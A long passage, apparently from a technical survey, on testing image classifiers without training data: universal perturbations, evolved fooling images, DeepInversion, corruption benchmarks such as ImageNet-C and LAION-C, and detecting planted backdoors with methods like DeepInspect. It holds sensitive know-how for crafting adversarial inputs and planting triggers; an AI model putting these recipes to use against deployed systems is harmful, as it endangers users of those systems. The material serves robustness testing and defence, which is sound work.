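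Huan and colleagues tested four network designs, fine-tuned on three sets of pictures, one of them private photographs from a cosmetics insurer. The average fooling rate was 25.9% when the tester used the right parent and 15.0% with a parent of a different design. Both rates are unimpressive given that the networks misclassify an average of 11.6% of unaltered pictures. The fooling rate counts changed answers, not errors, so the error rate can't simply be subtracted from it, but a tester who can't guess the parent evidently gains very little. GD-UAP and the original universal perturbations both did worse than Huan and colleagues' method on the fine-tuned networks, with rates between 13% and 24%, far below the figures in the table above.

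### Whole pictures from the weights

The same gradients can produce an entire input. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes "class impressions", which are made by starting from a noisy picture and repeatedly changing its pixels to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues used such pictures in place of real ones to make a universal perturbation. The pictures can also be used as tests themselves.

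In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced pictures that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Their main method, modelled on biological evolution, stores the best picture so far for each class. It randomly changes a copy of one of these pictures, then runs the network on the copy to get a score for each class. The copy replaces the stored picture for any class in which it scores higher. This method needs only the network's scores, although they also made fooling images by following gradients.

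Fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced images resembling television static that a network for reading handwritten digits labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, after 20,000 generations of changing pixels independently, the median confidence was only about 22%, though 45 classes had reached 99%. Evolving small formulas that draw patterns with repeated or symmetrical parts raised the median to 88%. Some of these patterns contain a distinctive detail of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

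Whether a fooling image counts as a vulnerability depends on which answers the network can give and how they are used. A classifier that must choose one of 1,000 objects cannot answer "none of these", so any answer to static is wrong, and the fault is high confidence in that answer. If a product acts automatically on answers above 99% confidence, static that scores 99.99% is a failure, and the tester can demonstrate it without an ordinary picture. If people review every answer, the same image matters much less. Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining with fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this cut the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. On digits it hardly helped, because the evolutionary search kept producing new fooling images.

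Pictures that people can recognise are more useful as seeds. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), by Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, describes DeepInversion, which recovers such pictures from a trained network. It starts with a batch of random noise and minimises

L(x̂, y) + α₁·TV(x̂) + α₂·‖x̂‖₂ + α₃·Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖₂ + ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − vₗ‖₂ )

where x̂ stands for the pictures and the α's set the relative weight of the terms.

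- L(x̂, y) is the ordinary classification loss for the chosen classes y. On its own, this term tends to give fooling images.
- TV(x̂), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it removes speckle.
- ‖x̂‖₂ keeps pixel values from becoming extreme.
- The sum over layers compares the pictures' effect inside the network with that of the training data. For each channel in layer l, μₗ and σ²ₗ are the mean and variance that the synthetic pictures produce, while mₗ and vₗ are the values that the network stored during training.

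The stored values come from batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals in each layer and keeps a running record of their mean and variance. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.25, while the current batch of pictures gives 2.3 and 4.0. The means differ by 1.5 and the variances by 3.75, and gradient updates change the pictures to reduce both differences. Matching thousands of channels at once makes the textures and shapes look much more natural.

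Yin and colleagues evaluated the pictures partly by training a new network on them from scratch. It classified 73.8% of real ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 77% for the network whose weights were used to make the pictures. A variant of their method adds a term that rewards pictures on which two networks give different answers. This is an attractive way to look for faults because at least one network must be wrong whenever a person can see that only one answer is right.

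Testing a network with its own pictures is somewhat circular. DeepInversion selects inputs that the network classifies confidently, so it won't show which ordinary pictures the network gets wrong. A person also has to check that each picture shows the intended object before using it as a seed for projected gradient descent. The method depends on stored statistics, which many transformers never record. In other networks, developers often merge the statistics into the neighbouring weights before release to make the network run faster, so a tester can't read them directly.

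Related searches can reconstruct the trigger of a planted backdoor, a subject for the section on backdoors.

### Scoring robustness on generated inputs

Two methods try to summarise a network's robustness in a single number without test images. *SynBench* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies to image encoders like those in the previous section. It uses two classes of random noise, drawn from bell curves with opposite centres. For data this simple, researchers can calculate the best possible classifier and how much robustness any classifier must give up to reach a particular accuracy.

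The tester passes the samples through the encoder and calculates the same trade-off from its outputs. The score is the area under the second curve divided by the area under the first. A low score means the encoder has made two easily separated groups harder to tell apart, or easier to confuse with a small change. Ko and colleagues reported that the scores of several vision transformers matched how well simple classifiers built on them performed on real tasks. This compares the scores mainly with accuracy, so it does not establish that the score would rank encoders correctly under attack.

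*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses more realistic samples. A generator trained on real pictures draws one of a requested class y, and the tester reads the classifier's scores p for it. Each picture contributes

√(π/2) · max( 0, p(y) − the highest score of any other class )

and the average over all pictures is the GREAT Score. If the classifier gives a generated cat 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the contribution is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.63. A misclassified picture contributes nothing. Under the assumptions of the proof, the average is a lower limit on the mean Euclidean change needed to fool the classifier on the generator's pictures. The calculation needs no gradients and one query per picture, and the researchers used it on commercial face-recognition services.

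Across 17 defended CIFAR-10 networks, the score's ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with RobustBench's, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Rescaling the networks' outputs to fit the results of actual attacks raised the correlation to about 0.90, but a tester who has to run attacks first saves less work.

Rescaling matters this much because the score depends entirely on confidence. A developer who multiplied every logit by 100, as in the earlier AutoAttack example, wouldn't change any of the network's answers, but nearly every correctly classified picture would then contribute close to the maximum of 1.25. GREAT Score is therefore reasonable for a quick comparison of similar networks from developers with no reason to cheat, but it shouldn't replace an attack. The generated pictures also introduce error. Even AutoAttack ranked the 17 networks somewhat differently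 on generated images than on real ones, with a correlation of about 0.73.

### One picture against several networks

"Universal" sometimes means that an attack works across networks rather than across pictures. Researchers at LETI, an electrotechnical university in St. Petersburg, studied such attacks on YOLO, a family of networks that find and label objects in images. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of YOLO neural network models*, Teterev, Trifonov and Levina (2024) looked for conditions under which one altered picture deceives several versions of YOLO. A later preprint, *Состязательная атака на нейронную сеть YOLO* ("Adversarial attack on the YOLO neural network"), gives the details.

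The method is white-box and starts from an ordinary picture. It computes the signs of the input gradient for each network, as in the fast gradient sign method, and counts the positions where two networks' signs differ. It then adjusts a single pattern of signs to be as close as possible to every network's pattern. The signs for YOLO versions 8, 9 and 10 differed from one another in 22% to 43% of positions, while those for version 11 differed from the other three in 56% to 79%.

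With ε = 0.10, the altered picture gave false-recognition figures of 46%, 72% and 24% for versions 8, 9 and 10, and 0% for version 11. These figures appear to be the networks' confidence in a false object in one generated picture, not a failure rate across many pictures. Teterev and colleagues attribute version 11's resistance to changes in its design.

Their numbers should be treated with some caution. Two unrelated sign patterns would differ in about half of all positions, so a difference of 79% would mean that two networks built for the same task have largely opposite gradients, which would be surprising. In addition, the printed formula counts matching signs, but the results make sense only as counts of differing signs. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends on the training data, but all four networks were trained on the same public dataset, COCO, so the experiment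 had no second dataset to test this.

### How data-free the methods are

A strictly data-free test would use no real examples to make the input, choose the method's settings or decide when to stop. Few of the methods above meet that standard.

| Method | Real data behind the test |
|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | 1,000 held-out images, to choose the version to keep |
| GD-UAP | 1,000 Pascal VOC photographs, to decide when to stop |
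| GD-UAP with mean and range | The same, plus the mean and range of the training data |
| PSP-UAP | ImageNet training images, to choose the settings |
| Attack through the parent network | An ordinary seed picture; the parent's own training data |
| LETI's YOLO method | An ordinary seed picture |
| Fooling images by evolution | None |
| DeepInversion | Averages of the training data, stored in the network |
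| SynBench | None |
| GREAT Score | The pictures from which the generator learned |

Some of these dependencies are harmless. Mopuri and Garg also allow the search to stop when the loss levels off, which removes the need for held-out pictures. DeepInversion's averages are already in the model file. PSP-UAP's settings are more of a concern. Lee and colleagues found that results changed little over a wide range of settings, but they checked this on ImageNet, so someone testing an X-ray network would have to assume that the same settings work for it.

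Of all the ways to make test inputs, using a generator can involve the most hidden real data, because the generator may itself have been trained on real examples. The GREAT Score experiments on CIFAR-10 used generators trained on CIFAR-10, which was also the source of the classifiers' training data. A tester may be able to download a suitable generator for road signs or common animals, but there may be none for rare medical scans, and training one takes far more real images than the test would have needed as seeds. By contrast, the generators used to build the data-free surrogates in the previous section learn only from the target's outputs.

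How well a test works on an unseen target also depends on whether the target shares training data with the surrogate. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, listed 18 techniques from the literature on transfer and found that researchers had nearly always tested them on targets that did. Papernot and colleagues' work was one of the few exceptions. The surrogate and the target usually had the same classes too. GD-UAP and PSP-UAP fit this pattern, since their main transfer results go from one ImageNet network to another. A tester whose target was trained on secret data should expect lower transfer rates.

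To test how well perturbations transfer without overlapping training data, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google with a crawler. They chose 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand, and trained surrogates on about 1,000 images per class. Some surrogates only distinguished one kind of object from everything else. Perturbations made against these lowered the accuracy of ImageNet networks by 11% to 21% on average, depending on the design of the network that produced the perturbations and the noise it received. The perturbations transferred without shared training data, but making them required a large amount of proxy data.

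Finally, every fooling rate in this section was measured on real pictures. Without any, a tester can make a universal perturbation but can't tell whether it changes 30% of answers or 90%, and GD-UAP's results on different networks cover nearly that whole range. Measuring the rate takes far fewer pictures than improving the perturbation. With 100 ordinary photographs, an observed rate of 58% would be accurate to within about ten points. The photographs don't need labels, because the fooling rate counts only changes of answer, but someone still has to check which of the changed answers are wrong.

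## Testing with corrupted inputs

Testers can also look for failures without crafting inputs. They take ordinary inputs whose correct answers they know, degrade them in ways that could happen in use, such as blur, fog or heavy compression, and measure how far accuracy falls. They don't need the training data or the weights, as long as they can see the labels the model predicts.

### How to build a corruption test

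1. Collect ordinary inputs of the kind the network will meet, with the right answer to each. Held-out test data or proxy data will do.
2. Run the network on them and record its accuracy.
3. Write a program for each corruption, with a setting for its strength. For noise, the program can compute x′ = x + σz for every pixel value, where z is a fresh random number and σ is the strength.
4. Choose several strengths, from barely noticeable to severe, and have a person check that the right answer is still clear at the strongest.
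5. Run the network on every corrupted copy and record the accuracy for each corruption at each strength.

Applying 15 corruptions at five strengths to 30 photographs of road signs gives 2,250 test pictures. These may show that fog lowers accuracy more than noise does, but they contain only 30 signs, so the accuracy figures are much less certain than they would be with 2,250 separate photographs. The same limit applies to *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a dataset that turns ten driving clips into 600 by simulating 12 camera faults at five severities.

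Severity levels have no common unit. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a test of driving models, uses levels 1, 3 and 5 of a graphics library's snow effect for "easy", "mid" and "hard" camera images, but simulates three snowfall rates for laser scanners. A result at "severity 3" therefore means little unless the tester reports the program and settings that produced the corruption.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

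Speech researchers already tested their systems on recordings with street noise, chatter and wind when Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a standard test for image classifiers. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to the held-out ImageNet pictures:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
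- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every picture. Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption within a severity, for example by giving each picture its own fog cloud.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To keep the hard ones from dominating the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. If E(s, c) is the percentage of pictures that the network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

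CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ E_base(1, c) + … + E_base(5, c) ]

Take one corruption with these error rates:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's errors (%) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Baseline's errors (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 400 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

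A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting each network's error rate on unaltered pictures:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [ E(s, c) − E_clean ] / Σₛ [ E_base(s, c) − E_base,clean ]

Suppose the network in the table gets 20% of unaltered pictures wrong and the baseline gets 50% wrong. Both then lose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percentage points of accuracy at the five severities, so the relative error is 150/150 = 100%. The network makes far fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures than the baseline, but corruption lowers the accuracy of both by the same amount.

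Something close to this had happened by 2019. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative score of 105.0, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Accuracy on unaltered pictures could also mislead a buyer. DenseNet-121 misclassified 25.6% of them, compared with 23.9% for ResNet-50, but had the better mCE, at 73.4.

Testers who use their own photographs can't reuse AlexNet's published errors. They can either run any other network on the same photographs as a baseline or set every baseline error to 100%, which makes the corruption error a plain average error rate.

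A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time. The score is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes, so the test needs no labels. When pictures slowly changed in scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps.

### Searching for the worst setting

ImageNet-C contains no rotations, shifts or partly covered objects, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), the researchers studied rotations and shifts, and instead of applying fixed amounts they searched for the most harmful one. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), a rotation by θ and a shift by (δu, δv) move the pixel at (u, v) to

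u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

The rotation angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift fully describe each change. The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. They chose the three numbers in four ways: one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, 200 steps of gradient search, and a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks, in per cent.

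| Dataset | Unaltered | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On ImageNet, a random rotation and shift lowers accuracy by about 13 points, and the worst one in the grid lowers it by about 45. The failures are also concentrated in certain pictures that fail at many angles and positions, which the average accuracy over random draws doesn't show. If every picture had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after a random draw, only about 1% would be classified correctly in all of ten draws, but 47.8% were.

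Part of the drop in accuracy might come from objects that slide out of the frame. To check, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough that no part of the picture was lost, and trained networks on the bordered pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search was even lower, at 15.4%.

Gradient search, the strongest method for small pixel changes, did badly here. When the researchers plotted the loss against angle and position, they found many low peaks where a search that only climbs tends to stop. Ten random draws did more damage than 200 gradient steps. A tester who can only send queries is at no disadvantage in this kind of test, because trying hundreds of combinations of three numbers is practical. It would be impossible to search the 268,203 separate values in a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels the same way.

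Searched corruptions lie between random corruptions and the crafted inputs of the earlier sections. A camera could produce these changes by accident, but the tester picks them by watching how the network responds. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average accuracy over many corruptions, and robustness to crafted inputs as accuracy under the worst small change. A searched corruption is the worst case within a small family of ordinary changes. Within such a family, the gap between the average and the worst case is much smaller than for independent pixel changes, where the crafted direction can be hundreds of times as effective as a random one.

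Testers can treat fog, blur and lighting in the same way, by trying every type and strength and keeping the worst result. Most published scores pick the worst corruption for a whole dataset, not for each picture. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) scores a network by its result on the most harmful of 15 corruptions. This is a milder test than choosing the worst corruption for each picture. Suppose fog makes a network fail on 20 of 100 pictures and blur makes it fail on a different 20. The worst single corruption leaves 80% accuracy, but choosing the worst for each picture leaves 60%. A tester who saves the network's answer for every corrupted copy can calculate both scores from the same queries.

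### Vision-language models in 2026

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. It used 42 corruptions, each at three severities, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. The table shows results for one model from each of the four families on 869 questions from the MMBench test.

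| Model | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Largest drop at low severity (points) | Largest drop over all 133 settings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 6.1 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 6.3 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 10.7 | 32.1 |

Most settings did little harm. A few caused the large drops, mainly upsampling (a resizing operation) and elastic stretching. Larger models were not necessarily safer, since Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the table, lost at most 26.3 points.

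How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much a corruption lowered accuracy. Averaged over nine models, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. A tester who only increased the severity of obvious corruptions would have missed the weakness to glass blur.

Turning the picture upside down hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity, and inverting the colours lowered the score by 10.1 points. Some of these wrong answers may not be failures. If a question asks which object is on top or what colour a car is, changing the picture also changes the right answer, but the scoring still uses the original answer.

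On a second test, MMMU-Pro, with 532 harder questions, the largest drops were only 5.6 to 14.5 points. The models made less use of the pictures there, so the small drops are not evidence of robustness. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 24.4% without them. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each drop by the accuracy that the pictures add. For this model, the pictures added 7.1 points and the worst corruption lowered accuracy by 7.4, so it scored slightly lower with the corrupted pictures than with none. With so few questions, though, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

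Corruption can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. They chose pictures on which corruption affects the answers, so their results don't show how common this is. Detecting this damage requires access to the models' confidence scores.

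### When the training data already contained the corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in their test, because that would make networks look more robust than they are. Such training can raise accuracy greatly. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, trained a network on handwritten digits and rotated the test digits. With the rotation setting at 60 degrees, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 75.0%. A network trained on digits rotated in the same way scored 98.8%.

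Developers may train large modern classifiers on corrupted images without intending to, because the pictures they collect from the web include many blurred, foggy and compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good ImageNet-C score can therefore mean either that a network generalises well or only that it has seen similar pictures in training. They found that the average accuracy of recent networks on ImageNet-C stays near or above 60% at every severity, so the test no longer separates them well.

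The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. They include rebuilding the picture from tiles of other pictures, redrawing it in bent vertical lines, covering it with shapes or stickers, and varying its brightness in a chequerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures fall into 16 classes, so random guessing would score about 6%.

| Network or observer | Mean accuracy on LAION-C (%) |
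|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best classifier | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, trained on web pictures | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 |
| Best human observer | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | 47.0 |

ResNet-50 gets 81.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right and EVA-G 89.8%, a gap much smaller than on the distorted ones. Newer models have since replaced the two commercial ones. The comparison with people needs some care, because each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, and at the highest strength the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think the best networks rely partly on what remains of the background. A tester looking for failures should leave out any distortion level at which people can't recognise the object either.

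To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on pictures with the vertical-line distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and from 19.4% to 90.0% at the highest strength. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. LAION-C will therefore no longer be a fair test of any network whose developer trains on it.

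Developers often add altered copies of their pictures during training, a practice called augmentation. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that augmentations meant to improve robustness worked well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions. Augmentation is also common for driving systems. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains its laser-scanner detector on six simulated corruptions, including rain and snow, at severity 4 of 5.

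A tester without the training data can't check which corruptions the network was trained on. If the developer trained it on simulated fog, a high score on that fog is real but gives little reason to expect a high score on sleet. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others. *RESBev* (2026), on driving perception, describes a protocol with separate results for five disturbances used in training and five others, including snow, darkness and a camera crash. An outside tester can do something similar by running the standard corruptions alongside new ones. A much larger drop on the new corruptions suggests that the network has learned to handle the standard ones specifically, though the new ones may simply be harder.

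### Whether simulated corruptions predict real failures

In use, a network may receive images affected by real fog, taken with another make of camera or showing objects in unfamiliar settings, rather than images altered by a corruption program. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to simulated changes carries over to real ones. For the real changes, they used only unmodified pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure.

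Accurate networks tend to do better on every set of pictures, so the researchers first removed that effect. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks to predict accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the old ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Suppose ordinary networks that score 80% on the old pictures get 70% on the new ones, and those that score 90% get 80%. A network that drops from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that drops from 90% to 76% has −4 points, even though it is more accurate on both sets.

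Among networks with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For crafted inputs, the correlation was −0.05. Training on far more images was the only method that helped across several real changes, and the benefit was small. At best, it narrowed the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

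Taori and colleagues don't conclude that corruption tests are useless. Averaging many corruptions might hide a few that do predict real failures, and brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most. In one exception among the real changes, networks trained on heavily altered pictures beat the prediction by 11.2 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Agnihotri and colleagues got a more favourable result for driving scenes. They tested more than 20 networks that label each pixel as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the Cityscapes street photographs. They scored each one on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They found a correlation of 0.759 between the two average scores and concluded that simulated corruptions are a reliable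 stand-in for real conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same finding from the same two datasets, so it adds no independent support.

Individual corruptions did not always match their real counterparts:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line prediction would explain about 75% of the variation for snow and 12% for fog. The poor match for night is expected, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

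The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so part of their correlation probably reflects the fact that better networks do better on both sets of pictures, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. The studies also tested different real changes, and bad weather resembles the corruptions much more closely than a new collection of ordinary photographs does. A buyer choosing between two driving networks can reasonably use the average corruption score as one guide. But a correlation only describes how networks compare with one another, so neither study allows a tester to estimate a network's accuracy in real fog from its 60% accuracy in simulated fog. Even a small set of real foggy photographs would give a better estimate.

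### Corruption robustness and crafted inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy digits and found that resistance to random noise gives little protection against crafted inputs. Good results on ImageNet-C therefore don't replace the searches in the earlier sections.

Evidence is mixed on whether defences against crafted inputs also help with corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against crafted inputs that other researchers had already broken. On the slowly changing sequences of a smaller version of ImageNet-P, its answers changed 41% less often than those of the same network without the defence. Taori and colleagues scored networks by their worst result across several nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks beat the prediction by 6.7 points on average, but those built on ResNet-50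 were still 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version, because adversarial training had lowered their overall accuracy.

Robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to rotations and shifts. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, the adversarially trained network had 1.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 6.0% compared with 2.8%. When they combined small crafted pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the accuracy losses roughly added up. Running the two searches only separately therefore underestimates how badly a network can do on a rotated image with small crafted changes.

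## Looking for planted backdoors without clean examples

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding its trigger, the input pattern that sets it off, to some training examples, relabeling them as a chosen class, and training the network as normal. A tester who can't inspect those examples has to look for the backdoor's effects on the network.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with a backdoor triggered by a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. The network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly but labelled digits with the square as the attacker's chosen class every time. Ordinary handwriting rarely reaches that corner, so a tester could run thousands of held-out digits without seeing anything wrong. Random noise is little better, because even if each of the 16 pixels had an even chance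 of being white, the full square would appear on average in only one of every 65,536 images.

Backdoors are easier to find when the tester has clean examples, which are ordinary inputs known to be free of the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector from 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all the clean examples to a given class. It repeats this for each class and reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small patch.

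Clean examples are often unavailable. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *FreeEagle* that people upload models to sharing sites without any validation data, and that similar pictures are hard to find for tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease.

A detector also has to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural weakness. Clean networks have universal perturbations too, so finding one fixed change that pushes most inputs into the same class does not prove that anyone tampered with the network. Most detectors therefore compare the classes with each other, or the whole network with clean ones, and look for an outlier.

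### Wang and colleagues' search from random noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, expected a trigger that overrides every other feature of a picture to cause very strong responses inside the network. A search for strong responses might then rediscover the trigger. They describe a picture x with a possible trigger as

x̂ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

where δ is the trigger's pattern and the mask m is 1 at the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. The search has five steps:

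1. Start with a picture of random noise.
2. Adjust m and δ to maximise Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x̂) − λ‖m‖₁. Here rᵢ is the response of unit i in the last hidden layer, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and the search adjusts them too, so that it can concentrate on the units most relevant to the backdoor.
3. Record how much the logit of each class has risen.
4. Repeat with other noise pictures and average the rises.
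5. If the average for some class exceeds a threshold, report a backdoor with that class as its target.

The search needs the network's weights but no images. Wang and colleagues tested it on 10 backdoored and 10 clean networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or a nine-class version of ImageNet, with small shapes or watermarks as triggers. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC was 0.99 when the search started from noise. It fell to 0.70 for weak backdoors that worked on only 30% of inputs with the trigger. AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, which a tester needs before using the method.

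Fu and colleagues later got much worse results with the method. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it found 76% of simple patch backdoors in ResNet-50 networks but none in VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It found 11% of all the backdoors they tested. They suggest that deeper networks allow a better reconstruction of the trigger. Fu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but the gap between their results and the earlier ones is too large to dismiss.

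Wang and colleagues also built a version for testers who have a few clean pictures. For each class, it finds one patch that changes the network's answer on all pictures from other classes, and a separate patch for each picture that moves it into the class. If the network's internal responses to the two kinds of patch are very similar, both probably exploit the same planted shortcut. With two to five pictures per class, this version found 82 of 85 backdoored networks and raised one false alarm on 85 clean ones. Neural Cleanse found 48 and raised 31 false alarms. Testers who can collect a few ordinary pictures of each class should do so before trying a data-free method.

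### DeepInspect's trigger generator

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, which is slow for a network with thousands of classes. DeepInspect trains a single generator that produces triggers for all of them:

1. Use model inversion to recover substitute pictures of every class from the network.
2. Train a generator that takes random numbers and a class t, and outputs a trigger. Reward it when the network labels the substitute pictures with the trigger added as t, and penalise triggers above a chosen size.
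3. Measure the size of the trigger for each class.
4. Check whether one class needs an unusually small trigger.

Suppose the sizes for seven classes are 20, 84, 88, 90, 92, 95 and 99. The median is 90, and the three smaller values lie 70, 6 and 2 below it. The median of those three distances is 6. Multiplying it by 1.4826, the usual correction for a bell curve, gives a typical spread of 8.9. The first class lies 70/8.9 = 7.9 spreads below the median, well above DeepInspect's cutoff of 2. If its size were 82, it would lie 0.9 spreads below the median, and the network would pass.

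Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because it uses only the network's scores. But they recover the pictures by gradient descent and train the generator through the fixed network, and both steps need the network's gradients. A tester who can only query the network would have to estimate those gradients, which takes the extra work described earlier.

DeepInspect detected all five backdoored networks in its tests and raised no false alarms on the clean versions. The networks had between 10 and 2,622 classes, and the triggers were squares and a watermark that covered 1% to 7% of the picture. But with only five networks, a detector that missed 45% of backdoors would still find all of them about one time in 20. If trigger sizes in clean networks followed a bell curve, at least one of 43 classes would also fall below the cutoff by chance in about 63% of networks, so a tester should first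 try the cutoff on clean networks with a similar number of classes.

DeepInspect can miss a backdoor when one trigger leads to several classes. On the ten-class digit task, it detected backdoors with three or five target classes but missed one with seven. With seven targets, most classes have small triggers, so a small trigger is no longer unusual.

The generator can also help repair the networks. Chen and colleagues added its triggers to some of the recovered pictures, labelled them correctly and trained the networks further on them. The share of inputs on which the triggers worked fell from 97–100% to 7–10%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than a percentage point in most cases, and the repair used no clean data.

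### FreeEagle and the network's middle layers

A trigger may be a photo filter or a real object in the scene, and neither is easy to reconstruct as a patch. A trigger may also work only on certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on every class, so it tends to miss these backdoors.

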